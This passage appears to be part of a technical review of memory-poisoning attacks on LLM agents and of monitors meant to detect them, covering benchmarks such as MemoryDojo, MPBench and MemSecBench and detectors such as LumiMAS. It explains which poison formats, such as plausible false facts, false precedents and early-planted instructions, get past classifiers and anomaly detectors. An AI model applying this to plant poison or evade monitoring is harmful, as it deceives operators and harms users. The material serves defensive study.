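Most of these agents started with an empty memory, which is unusual for an assistant someone has used for months. In the last 31 trajectories, the researchers first loaded the agent's memory with 38 to 62 harmless conversations from *LongMemEval* (2024), a benchmark for the long-term memory of chat assistants. The agent then worked through a sequence of tasks from mixed domains, with the poison in the first task. The researchers ran each trajectory four times, once for each domain's attack goal, making 124 attacks per memory system.

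With the old conversations, insertion hardly changed, but every system retrieved the poison less often than in the same task sequences without them. Retrieval fell from 70% to 38% of later tasks in A-MEM and from 74% to 44% in Memora. The poison had to compete with many other entries for a limited number of places in the context. When it reached the context, agents using these two systems followed it about as often as before.

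| System | Retrieval, no earlier history | Retrieval, with history | Later-task reach, with history | Trajectory-level reach, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 4.66% | 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 1.54% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 2.58% | 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 5.32% | 45.16% |

Letta changed the most. Its agents acted on the poison in 14% of later tasks without the history, the highest rate of any system, and in none with it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the older memories affected what the background process moved into the fixed block and how it summarised new material. Another of their tests fits this explanation. When they planted the tuned poison halfway through a single-domain trajectory instead of at the beginning, Letta's later-task reach dropped from 46% to 7%, while Mem0's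 rose slightly. An instruction that arrives early seems much more likely to get into the block.

Relying on this as protection would be risky. The old conversations were about unrelated matters, such as which documentaries to watch, whereas a purchasing agent's memory would mostly contain purchases. Those entries might crowd out the poison more effectively because they resemble the new requests. But an attacker who knows what the agent does can write poison that resembles those requests too.

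The poison also had less effect on tasks from other domains and on tasks later in the trajectory. In mixed trajectories without the old history, agents using A-MEM acted on the poison in 22% of later tasks from the domain it was meant for, but in only 3.5% of tasks from other domains. The poison was still in their context for 66% of those other tasks, but they mostly ignored it. In four of the systems, later-task reach declined as the trajectory went on but did not disappear. More than 30 tasks after the poison had entered, it was still about 15% in Letta.

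### What this leaves for a monitor to find

The results for Memora with the old history show how difficult detection could be. The percentages correspond to 2,596 later tasks over 124 attacks. The poison was in the agent's context in 1,147 of these tasks, and the agent acted on it in 138. Those 138 tasks came from 56 trajectories, so on average an affected trajectory had two or three bad tasks out of about 21.

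Suppose a monitor looks only at what the agent does, and it catches every one of the 138 tasks. Its recall then depends on what counts as a poisoned run:

- If every task after the poisoning counts, recall is 5.3%.
- If only tasks with the poison in the context count, it is 12%.
- If the whole trajectory counts as one run, it is 45%.

All of these describe the same perfect performance, so a recall figure means little unless the researchers also state its unit. The same is true of false positive rates, which can be measured per step or per run. For Letta, the same monitor would find nothing, although the poison was in memory after the first session in 96% of trajectories.

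Watching for failed tasks would not help much in detecting the poison. With the old history in place, poisoned agents completed between 70% and 83% of their tasks, depending on the memory system, which Yang and colleagues report was only slightly lower than without poison. The tuned poison did more damage in some single-domain tests. Agents using Letta completed 54% of tasks with it, compared with 69% with the untuned version. But when agents regularly fail a fifth or more of their tasks, an operator has little reason to suspect poison after another failure.

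At the end of each trajectory that included old conversations, the researchers asked a question about them. Poisoned agents using A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0 answered these questions less well, which was a less obvious side effect of the poisoning. To check for poisoning, an operator could occasionally ask similar questions with known answers, but ordinary forgetting would also lower the score.

When an agent acts on the poison, the action may be easy to see, as with a transfer to an unknown account. But the cause may be dozens of sessions earlier, and a monitor that examines one session at a time would have no record of it. MemoryDojo also uses implicit retrieval, so a log of tool calls would not show the poison being retrieved.

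Yang and colleagues did not evaluate any defences, including checks on stored entries, and left them to future work. The benchmark therefore gives no detection or false alarm rate for a real monitor. It does include a tool that records each memory write, the resulting changes in the store and the memories supplied to each later session. In the Letta trajectory with the email instruction, this record links the memory given to the agent before session 20 to the write in session 1. An operator with the same record could trace an unexplained email back to the session in which the instruction was stored.

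## False facts that contain no command

MemoryDojo planted only instructions, but Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, also tested false statements that contain no command. They built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 poisoning attempts, and ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, two openly published personal agents. They also measured how well four existing prompt-injection defences detected the poisoned text.

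### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels. The purchasing agent from the earlier example might use all of them in an ordinary month:

- **An explicit request.** An employee asks the agent to remember that the firm pays by bank transfer.
- **A standing policy.** The operator's instructions include a line about saving anything useful. The agent notes, without being asked, that a supplier closes in August.
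- **Summarising.** A long price comparison fills the context. The model condenses it to make room, and the summary goes into memory.
- **A reusable procedure.** The agent completes its first import order and saves the steps as a procedure for the next one.

An outside attacker can use each channel, but each requires different text. To use the first channel, a web page has to imitate the employee's request. Under a standing policy, the text only has to look useful. A claim in a long document has to seem important enough to be included in the summary, and a harmful step has to become part of a task that the agent completes successfully.

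The false supplier address in March entered through the standing policy. Nobody asked the agent to save it, and the page didn't either.

### Weaknesses in the model, the prompt and the system

The study lists nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable:

| Layer | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Model | It does not separate instructions from data; it loses track of which source made a statement |
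| Prompt | The saving policy is vague; the instructions for summarising ignore where content came from |
| System | Nothing checks an entry before the write; all sources share one context; long outside text can trigger summarising; nothing checks a new procedure; later revisions build on a bad step |

Commands work because of the first weakness. If a web page in the context contains what looks like a request to remember something, the model may follow it as if the employee had written it.

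A model that ignored every injected command could still fail to track where its information came from. When choosing what to save, it may treat an address from a web page as just as credible as a payment rule from an employee.

Vague policies on what to save make this worse, because a supplier's address is something a purchasing agent should remember. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation for Hermes, lists facts about the environment, conventions and completed work among the things the agent saves unprompted. It also lists what to skip, such as trivial information, large blocks of data and facts that are easy to look up again, but none of these exclusions concerns whether the source is trustworthy.

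The last of the four important weaknesses is that a save usually goes straight into storage. The documentation for Hermes describes more protection than the study does. According to Nous Research, Hermes scans new entries for invisible characters and signs of prompt injection or credential theft. Users can also require approval for every save, but this is off by default. The scan would probably let the supplier's address through, and a person asked to approve it would have to know or look up the right one.

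OpenClaw now addresses the loss of sources more directly by recording where memory files came from. It keeps files marked as untrusted out of the context that it loads automatically. It excludes whole files, so useful notes are left out along with the suspect one. Knowing where a statement came from also doesn't establish whether it is true, since a supplier that really moves will announce it through untrusted sources such as email or its website.

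### What a filter can see

Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if the raw text contains a pattern that a classifier could recognise, such as an order to remember something or a condition attached to that order. A weak-signal attack has no such pattern, and the agent saves the text because it meets the policy for what to save.

MPBench contains six classes of attack:

- An **explicit command** orders the agent to save something.
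- A **conditional command** takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply.
- **Repetition** restates a claim in several places so that a summary will keep it.
- A **plausible fact** presents a falsehood as ordinary knowledge, like the supplier's address.
- A **false precedent** is an invented record of a past task that went well, which the agent may later use as a model.
- A **poisoned procedure** places a harmful step in a task that the agent then saves as a reusable method.

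The first three count as strong-signal and the others as weak-signal. Repetition is a borderline case, because a repeated claim need not contain a command. The test cases for this class ranged from imperative wording to claims written in a document's natural style. A filter that reads one passage at a time would flag only the most obvious of these as injections.

### How often the two agents saved and used the poison

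Each test first gives the agent a task that exposes it to poisoned text. A separate language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the planted content or a paraphrase of it. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it does. In a second session, the agent receives a related request, and the researchers check whether its response reflects the planted entry. They calculate this retrieval success rate only for entries the agent had saved. It covers both retrieval and use, which Pulipaka and colleagues measured separately.

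Averaged over the two agents, attack success was 50.46% and retrieval success was 41.05%. Neither figure describes either agent well:

| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used once saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used once saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
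| Repetition | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Poisoned procedure | Weak | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

OpenClaw has no result for poisoned procedures because it doesn't turn finished tasks into procedures by itself.

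Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that changed the agent's later behaviour. This is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes for plausible facts, and about 9% and 70% for conditional commands.

Hermes saved false facts (weak-signal content) almost as often as commands (strong-signal content), at 65% and 68% on average. It then acted on 46% of the saved facts and 83% of the saved commands. Hermes may have acted on fewer facts because a stored fact matters only when a task depends on it, whereas a stored command specifies what to do. The study did not test this explanation.

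In the email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers gave the agent the poisoned text directly, in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted outside data. In practice an agent would fetch the text with a tool and might get no such warning, so the real rates could be higher. Both agents also ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to that model.

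### Are eager agents more exposed?

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents are proportionally easier to poison the more freely they write and retrieve memories. Their comparison covers only two systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, which is too few to establish a proportion, and the two differ in many ways besides how readily they save memories.

The results by class give the idea some support. The gap between the two agents was smallest on conditional commands, where Hermes saved the poison 8 percentage points more often, and largest on plausible facts, at 56 points. An agent can save a command just by obeying it, but it has to decide by its own policy whether to keep a fact. If Hermes has the looser policy, the gap should therefore be largest on facts.

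A separate benchmark found much less difference between the agents. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, ran 310 poisoning cases on OpenClaw and Hermes with three models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5. When each agent used its own built-in memory, the results were as follows:

| Model | OpenClaw: poison saved | Hermes: poison saved | OpenClaw: full attack | Hermes: full attack |
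|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.13% | 92.26% | 59.03% | 64.52% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.81% | 59.35% | 41.29% | 34.84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.42% | 81.94% | 57.10% | 60.00% |

In a full attack, the agent saves the poison, recalls it in a later task, adopts it and produces the intended harmful result. On average, this happened in 52% of cases on OpenClaw and 53% on Hermes. Changing the model made far more difference than changing the agent. It shifted the share of poison that Hermes saved by 33 points, about as much as the average gap between the two agents in MPBench.

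The way poison entered memory may explain the disagreement. In the complete example that Chen, Xie and colleagues print, the user asks the agent to read some handover notes and save a particular rule from them. User messages were the most common route for poison in their benchmark, at 135 of the 310 cases. Even an otherwise cautious agent will usually save something when asked directly. The two studies are compatible if an agent's eagerness to save matters mainly for content that nobody asked it to keep.

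The agents' eagerness can't fully explain the results. When Chen, Xie and colleagues replaced the built-in memories with Mem0, the full attack succeeded in 57% of cases on Hermes and 44% on OpenClaw. With A-MEM, it succeeded in 48% on Hermes and 50% on OpenClaw. They ran each case only once per configuration, so differences as small as the one with A-MEM may be due to chance.

Dash and colleagues' account of how the agents' memories worked is also open to doubt. They attribute OpenClaw's low retrieval success to a design that consults memory only when the agent calls a search tool. But OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a main memory file that loads at the start of a session, and daily notes that load automatically in some cases. For Hermes, they attribute part of the difference to summarising that begins at 2,200 characters. But according to Nous Research, writes fail with an error at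 that limit, and the agent then has to shorten or remove entries itself because Hermes does not compact its memory automatically. Both projects change quickly, so the versions in the study may have worked differently.

A better test would keep the agent and the model fixed and vary only the saving policy. It would also have to count how many useful memories a stricter policy loses, because an agent could avoid memory poisoning just by saving nothing.

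### What the prompt-injection defences caught

MPBench includes 2,997 harmless examples, some of which contain information that the agent ought to save, so Dash and colleagues could measure false alarms as well as detections for four defences. PIGuard is a small classifier, while PromptArmor prompts a 70-billion-parameter language model to look for injections. CommandSans and DataFilter are designed to remove injected instructions from text.

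The researchers tested each defence as published, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning:

| Defence | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
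| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

Every published version caught fewer than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than poisoned text, which makes it useless as an alarm here. PromptArmor had the best balance, with an overall recall of 67.67% and a false positive rate of 1%. However, the test set had about three strong-signal attacks for every two weak-signal ones. If an attacker used only weak-signal text, PromptArmor's recall would fall to 42.5%.

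If an agent read 100,000 documents and 100 of them contained a weak-signal attack, PromptArmor would catch about 42 of the attacks and flag about 1,000 harmless documents, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

Dash and colleagues report mixed results from retraining, though they say it brought no meaningful improvement and conclude that the weakness is structural. Retraining cut CommandSans's false positive rate from 45% to under 9%. It raised PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks from 18% to 47%, but also led to about 16 times as many false alarms. In the example above, the retrained PIGuard would catch about 47 poisoned documents and flag more than 5,300 harmless ones.

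PromptArmor recognised over two-fifths of the weak-signal text, so the study also isn't quite right to call such text indistinguishable from legitimate content. Part of the reason may be that the attackers' goals in MPBench included stealing credentials and getting around authentication, and a statement about either can look suspicious however calmly it is worded. Another may be that the researchers generated the test cases with Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that PromptArmor used to judge them. Neither clue would help detect a well-written page that gives a false address for a bearing supplier.

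### False policies chosen to look genuine

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, made the text harder to recognise. They set up three agents that prepare reports from a shared store of 90 genuine documents, and added one false policy document at a time. Each false document read like ordinary compliance guidance, but led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibited in reports.

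One of the four classifiers tested was AprielGuard, whose training specifically covered memory poisoning. It flagged every entry from two older attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA (which works through ordinary user queries). It did not flag the false policies in any of 508 checks.

Those 508 checks came from only 70 documents, which the researchers checked at several points and in some cases over several sessions. Most of the documents came from a pool in which human reviewers had kept only those they rated as plausible and of little concern. So the result shows that carefully chosen false text can get past a specialised classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier misses every false policy.

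Ahad and colleagues compared runs with and without each document, using the model gpt-oss-20b. For the 65 documents that had any effect, the share of the three agents' outputs containing a prohibited identifier rose by an average of 69 percentage points. Some of the documents never named the identifier and only described a procedure that led the agents to include it, so a filter that searched stored documents for its name would have missed them.

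The paper's abstract reports no detections by any of the four classifiers, but the detailed results show some. WildGuard, a general safety classifier, flagged 14% of the documents when they entered the store and 30% of the final reports. LlamaGuard 3, another general classifier, flagged none of the documents but 20% of the reports. Both flagged a larger share of the agents' reports than of the documents that had misled the agents.

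### Evidence outside the text

If the wording of a statement does not show that it is false, a defender has to compare the statement or its effects with something else. A supplier's address may disagree with past invoices or an approved vendor register. The identifiers in a report may break the firm's data rules or be absent from earlier reports. Checking a statement requires another source that the attacker has not also changed, while spotting unusual effects requires a record of how the system normally acts.

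Dash and colleagues recommend a version of this approach. Their monitor would check each candidate memory against what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which outside addresses it may contact. It wouldn't need a list of known attacks, but they did not build or test it. Its rules would also need to be as specific as a vendor register, which lists each supplier's address.

Noticing odd behaviour doesn't reveal its cause. Ahad and colleagues tested published methods for diagnosing failures on 64 failures that they had produced with poisoned documents. One method attributed all 64 to the model. A firm that accepted this diagnosis might retrain the model and leave the false policy in the store, where the agents would find it again for the next report.

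## A learned baseline for a whole multi-agent system

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025; presented at the AAMAS conference, May 2026) builds a baseline by training small neural networks on thousands of harmless runs. In a multi-agent system, agents share a task and one agent's output becomes another's input. LumiMAS monitors the whole group because an error in one agent's work may only become visible in another's.

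Solomon and colleagues tested the same detectors on malicious web pages and on a poisoned document store, and reported false positive rates for both. The detectors did well on the web pages and poorly on the document store.

### From a log to a score

One application in the study reviews home inspections. Three agents read an inspection report, identify the problems, estimate repair costs and write a summary, using a retrieval database. LumiMAS reduces each run to a single number, which is higher for more unusual runs.

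It first logs an event whenever the application or an agent starts or finishes, and for every model call, tool use and error. The entries include details such as how long a call took and how many tokens it used (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

LumiMAS then computes two descriptions of the run from this log. The operational description has 35 numbers for each agent's turn, including its duration, token counts, number of model calls, failed tool calls and repeated actions. These numbers contain a lot of information about how the work went but almost none about what the agents wrote. For the text description, a small language model turns each output of the agents' models into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

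Both descriptions go to autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild the original from them. In the home-inspection application, the text autoencoder compresses all of a run's embeddings into 32 numbers. *A Showcase of the Use of Autoencoders in Feature Learning Applications* (2020) explains why this helps to find anomalies. The network can rebuild whatever its training examples have in common without storing it in the compressed numbers, so those numbers can hold the differences between examples. An input unlike any of the training examples loses information in the compression, so the rebuilt version is wrong.

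A run is a sequence, so LumiMAS uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads items in order and keeps a record of earlier ones. The network can learn, for example, that a long research turn usually comes before a short summary.

Solomon and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on harmless runs. The score for a new run is its reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. Suppose a run's description had only three numbers, scaled so that 0 is typical. An ordinary run described by 0.1, −0.2 and 0 might be rebuilt as 0, −0.1 and 0.1, for an error of 0.01. A very long run described by 4, 5 and 3 might be rebuilt as 1, 2 and 1, for an error of about 7.3, because the network has only learned to rebuild typical runs.

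The operational detector and the text detector each use one description. A third, combined detector passes the compressed versions of both descriptions through another autoencoder.

The method assumes that failures make a run look abnormal, and that an autoencoder reconstructs abnormal runs badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) found that the second assumption can fail on tabular and image data, including in networks that compressed their input heavily. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability. A run that scores twice as high as another isn't necessarily twice as likely to be poisoned.

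### Choosing the threshold

LumiMAS raises an alarm only when a score exceeds a threshold, and it needs examples of attacks to set that threshold. For each application, Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a validation set of 200 runs, half of them with failures.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

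The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. It also depends on the proportion of runs that are poisoned, because precision does. On a test set where half the runs are poisoned, a detector that flags every run has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.667. A detector with a lower F1 score on that test set is therefore worse, by this measure, than flagging every run.

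An operator without examples of attacks could choose the threshold from harmless runs alone, for instance at the score that only 1% of them exceed. That would set the false positive rate but leave recall unknown. The study doesn't report results for a threshold chosen this way.

Solomon and colleagues simulated over 2,000 harmless runs in each of seven applications, and tested each detector on 200 further runs, half of which contained failures. Most of the applications ran on CrewAI, a framework for building groups of agents, and two ran on the similar LangGraph. The agents used GPT-4o mini, and in some repeat tests o3-mini. Both models are far behind those of late 2026. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on escape-room puzzles. Groups running on GPT-4.1, which is newer than both models, solved 17% of the rooms, while groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 solved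 48%. A stronger model might work more consistently, which would make unusual runs easier to spot, but it might also find more ways to do the same task.

### Web pages that cause loops and a database that misleads

Two of the attacks in the study came from outside sources. In one, five agents were writing an Instagram post about a product, and a malicious web server gave them pages with false instructions. The pages led an agent to follow one deceptive link after another, which wasted time and computing power. In the other, the researchers put false information in the database behind the home-inspection application, and its agents retrieved it. The researchers call this memory poisoning, although the agents did not write the false information into the database themselves.

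They compared the detectors with LogBERT (2021) and with language models acting as judges. LogBERT is a neural network that learns which events normally occur together in a log, and in this comparison it received only the sequence of event types. The judges received each agent's input and output, with a list of possible failures, and had to decide whether something was wrong.

| Detector | Loops: F1 | Loops: recall | Loops: false positives | Database: F1 | Database: recall | Database: false positives |
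|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 0.944 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 0.626 | 80.0% | 75.4% |
| Text | 0.910 | 91.2% | 9.2% | 0.714 | 71.2% | 28.2% |
| Combined | 0.941 | 94.2% | 6.0% | 0.536 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Combined before compression | 0.982 | 99.4% | 3.0% | 0.745 | 81.8% | 38.0% |
| LogBERT | 0.960 | 97.0% | 5.2% | 0.765 | 86.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.681 | 96.6% | 87.2% | 0.814 | 89.0% | 29.6% |
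| GPT-4o mini judge | 0.613 | 75.0% | 69.8% | 0.853 | 82.4% | 10.8% |

An agent that keeps following links makes more model calls, uses more tokens, takes longer and repeats the same action. All of these are among the 35 operational numbers, and they would be unusual whatever the pages contained, so the attack is visible in them.

An agent that retrieves a false repair cost can search the database, read the result and write a summary of about the usual length, just as it would with the right cost. The operational detector flagged 80% of the poisoned runs but also 75% of the harmless ones, and its F1 score is lower than that of a program that flags every run. The combined detector did even worse, apparently because the operational description added more noise than information.

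Solomon and colleagues also tried joining the two descriptions before compression rather than after. This increased the F1 score on the poisoned database from 0.536 to 0.745. This version caught more poisoned runs than the text detector alone but also raised more false alarms.

False information can change what the agents write, which gives the text detector a signal. But an embedding represents the general meaning of a whole output, so it will probably hardly change if the only difference is one wrong figure or address. The false supplier address from the purchasing example would therefore be hard to detect.

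LogBERT's result complicates the explanation because it scored higher on the poisoned database than every version of LumiMAS, despite having no access to the text. The poison must have changed the sequence of events in at least some runs, perhaps because agents made extra searches when the retrieved information did not fit. Solomon and colleagues say that LogBERT does poorly when a failure leaves the structure of the log unchanged, but they don't discuss why it did comparatively well here. Rules about the order of tool calls might detect the same kind of change.

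The judges showed the opposite pattern, doing well on the database and very poorly on the loops. They read one agent's input and output at a time, and a single visit to a misleading page may look ordinary. They also flagged most harmless runs of the Instagram application, possibly because their instructions counted any unsupported claim as a hallucination (a model's invented statement), and advertising copy is full of such claims. A larger judge wasn't reliably better, as GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o on the poisoned database. Letting the GPT-4o judge search the web lowered its F1 score on that database from 0.814 to 0.749.

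The main argument for a learned baseline over a judge is that it is faster and takes less compute. The combined detector took an average of 0.057 seconds per decision, while the fastest judges took more than eight seconds and processed thousands of tokens.

### Is the combined detector the best choice?

The study presents the combined detector as the most stable of the three. It reports that this detector averaged an F1 score of 0.754 and a false positive rate of 26.7% over seven failure scenarios, which also include hallucination, social bias and three attacks through the user's input.

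In the published results, the text detector has better averages over the same seven scenarios, with an F1 score of about 0.77, a false positive rate of about 25%, and slightly higher recall. Adding the operational description in this way therefore did not help on average for these applications, mainly because of the failure on the poisoned database.

The ranking changed when the agents used o3-mini. On the poisoned database, the combined detector scored 0.750 and the text detector 0.677. LogBERT and the GPT-4o judge still scored higher, at 0.768 and 0.830. Solomon and colleagues did not repeat the looping attack with this model.

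The LumiMAS paper advises users to choose a detector according to the failures they expect. This advice works for an operator who mainly worries about runaway costs, because loops show up clearly in the operational numbers. For poisoned data, the best version of LumiMAS depended on which model the agents used, so an operator would need to test several versions on labelled attacks from their own system.

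### Misinformation in the user's request

LumiMAS did much better in a test explicitly labelled misinformation. The test used a three-agent trip planner, again running on GPT-4o mini. The main results average this attack with two others, but the appendix lists it separately.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 0.783 | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Text | 0.877 | 96.4% | 23.4% |
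| Combined | 0.833 | 88.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.800 | 100% | 50.0% |

In this test, the researchers added the false information to the user's own input, whereas the employee's request in the purchasing case contained none.

The difference could make detection easier. Adding text to a request makes it longer, and input length is one of the 35 operational numbers. The agents also receive the false information at the start, so it can affect the whole run. A detector might therefore have reacted to the extra text rather than to its falsity. Adding true information of the same length to some harmless requests would have shown whether it did, but the study reports no such test.

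Results also varied between applications. On LangGraph, the combined detector scored 0.990 on misinformation in a story-writing application with five agents, but only 0.698 in a version of the trip planner. The text detector scored 0.955 and 0.893 respectively. These results don't show how well LumiMAS would detect a falsehood that the agents found for themselves. The poisoned database is a closer test of that, and there the text detector caught 71% of the poisoned runs rather than 96%.

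### Ten thousand runs

In normal use, a much smaller share of runs would be poisoned than in these test sets. Suppose the home-inspection application does 10,000 runs and 100 of them are poisoned. At the rates in the study, the text detector would catch 71 of them. It would also flag 28.2% of the 9,900 harmless runs, about 2,790 false alarms, so only 2.5% of its alarms would be correct.

A run that raises an alarm is about two and a half times as likely to be poisoned as a run picked at random, which has a 1% chance. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, checking all of them would take almost 240 hours, and 29 poisoned runs would still go undetected.

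| Detector and attack | Caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, poisoned database | 71 | about 2,790 | 2.5% |
| Combined before compression, poisoned database | 82 | about 3,760 | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o mini judge, poisoned database | 82 | about 1,070 | 7% |
| Combined, loops | 94 | about 590 | 14% |
| Combined before compression, loops | 99 | about 300 | 25% |

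Even for the looping attack, which LumiMAS detects well, six out of every seven alarms from the combined detector would be false. This is the base-rate effect that Axelsson described.

The example also shows why F1 scores from balanced test sets can mislead. On the poisoned database, joining the descriptions before compression gave a higher F1 score than the text detector, but it has lower precision when only 1% of runs are poisoned. At that rate, the text detector's F1 score would fall from 0.71 to about 0.05, although its recall and false positive rate stay the same.

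An operator could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, and Solomon and colleagues recommend adjusting it to the application. Their own threshold suits a setting where half of the runs contain a failure. But a higher threshold would also miss more attacks, and they report no recall figures for stricter settings. For half of the alarms to be correct at a recall of 71%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.7%. Each test set had only 100 harmless runs, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 1%. Measuring a rate as low as 0.7% would take thousands of harmless runs.

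### A second model that checks the alarms

LumiMAS's second stage examines only the runs that a detector has flagged. A language model reads the log and labels the run as harmless or as one of five kinds of failure: bias, hallucination, direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection or memory poisoning. The model's instructions describe expected behaviour in general terms. For example, every agent should keep to its role and use only authorised tools. The specifics come from the log, which contains each agent's task description and expected output. If the model labels the run as harmless, LumiMAS cancels the alarm.

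This reduced false positives by about 60% on average. Solomon and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of recall as slight, but the detailed results in the appendix show some large drops:

| Attack and detector | Recall: before | Recall: after | False positives: before | False positives: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, combined | 97% | 85% | 3% | 0% |
| Poisoned database, text | 76% | 71% | 38% | 10% |
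| Poisoned database, operational | 83% | 73% | 75% | 19% |
| Misinformation, text (CrewAI) | 99% | 84% | 36% | 8% |
| Misinformation, text (LangGraph) | 88% | 69% | 9% | 0% |

The figures before the second stage differ slightly from the earlier ones because the main results are averages over five training runs.

For the poisoned database, the second stage is clearly worthwhile. In 10,000 runs, 100 of them poisoned, adding it to the text detector would cut false alarms from about 3,760 to about 990, while reducing the number of poisoned runs caught from 76 to 71. Precision would rise from 2% to nearly 7%, which is still low.

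The benefit is less certain for the loops. The second stage removed all three false alarms in the test set, but it also dismissed 12 of the 97 attacks that the detector had caught. Zero false alarms in 100 harmless runs is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be almost 300 false alarms in the example.

The second stage often got the kind of failure wrong. It recognised 95% of the harmless runs and 78% of the biased ones, but mislabelled most cases of indirect injection and memory poisoning. It tended to label attacks as hallucinations. Solomon and colleagues suggest that this happens because an attack can make an agent's output disagree with its input, as a hallucination does.

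A wrong label doesn't invalidate the alarm, but an operator who reads "hallucination" might blame the model and leave the false passage in the database. The diagnostic methods that Ahad and colleagues tested carry the same risk.

Another model in LumiMAS looks for the root cause, but it only identifies the agent that first behaved abnormally. If the database is poisoned, that agent's only mistake may have been to retrieve a document and rely on it. The written explanations can contain more detail, and three experts rated them 7.3 out of 10 on average. The operator would still have to identify the document to remove the poison.

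### When the system itself changes

A learned baseline describes the system as it was during training. Solomon and colleagues tested what happens when a developer changes the trip planner without retraining the detector:

| Version of the trip planner | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 25% |
| One agent's description reworded | 90% | 27% |
| Weather tool added | 100% | 89% |

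Rewording one agent's description made little difference to the detector, but giving the agents a weather-checking tool made it almost useless. It caught every attack, but only because it flagged nearly every run. On 9,900 harmless runs, false alarms would rise from about 2,500 to 8,800. The change was harmless, and travellers might well want a weather forecast in their itinerary.

Solomon and colleagues conclude that some changes, such as replacing a tool, require retraining, and they recommend retraining periodically in any case. Training the combined detector took less than five minutes on a graphics processor and a little over an hour without one. Collecting the data is probably harder, since the study used more than 2,000 harmless runs for each application. A developer can simulate these runs, as the researchers did, but simulated requests may not resemble what customers ask for.

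If the developer uses live runs instead and the database already contains a false passage, the poison could become part of the baseline. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* cites earlier research that warned of the same problem with anomalies in training data. To avoid this, someone has to check the database before collecting the runs, even though the monitor was meant to make that check easier.

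Agents with long-term memory make the baseline harder to maintain, because their behaviour changes without any software update. A purchasing agent that has learned the firm's preferred suppliers may search less and decide faster than it did in its first week, and a monitor trained on that first week might flag the improvement as an anomaly. The study tested a reworded description and a new tool, but not a growing memory.

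### Other learned baselines

Some of these weaknesses may be particular to LumiMAS, so it helps to compare it with similar detectors. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) also trains a recurrent autoencoder (one that reads a run step by step) on harmless runs. The network additionally learns to give a task and a suitable plan similar representations, so it can also flag a plan that doesn't fit its task.

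On a balanced validation set, reconstruction error alone gave an F1 score of 0.75, and matching the plan to the task gave 0.82. Together they reached 0.92, but most of the test anomalies that Advani created were easier to recognise than a false fact. In these, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into a good plan, such as closing the music app in the middle of a request for music. If an agent sends an order for bearings to a false address, however, its plan still fits the task of ordering bearings.

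Advani also used labelled anomalies to choose the threshold, so this method needs them too. It did worse on long runs, with an F1 score of 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of more than ten, because the network compresses every run into a vector of the same size. It caught 86% and 92% of the runs in two outside collections of failed runs, but neither collection contained harmless runs, so the false positive rate could not be measured on them.

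Ma and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 25 detectors on the escape-room puzzles. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold or depend on how common the errors are. The errors in this benchmark were the agents' own mistakes, not the result of attacks.

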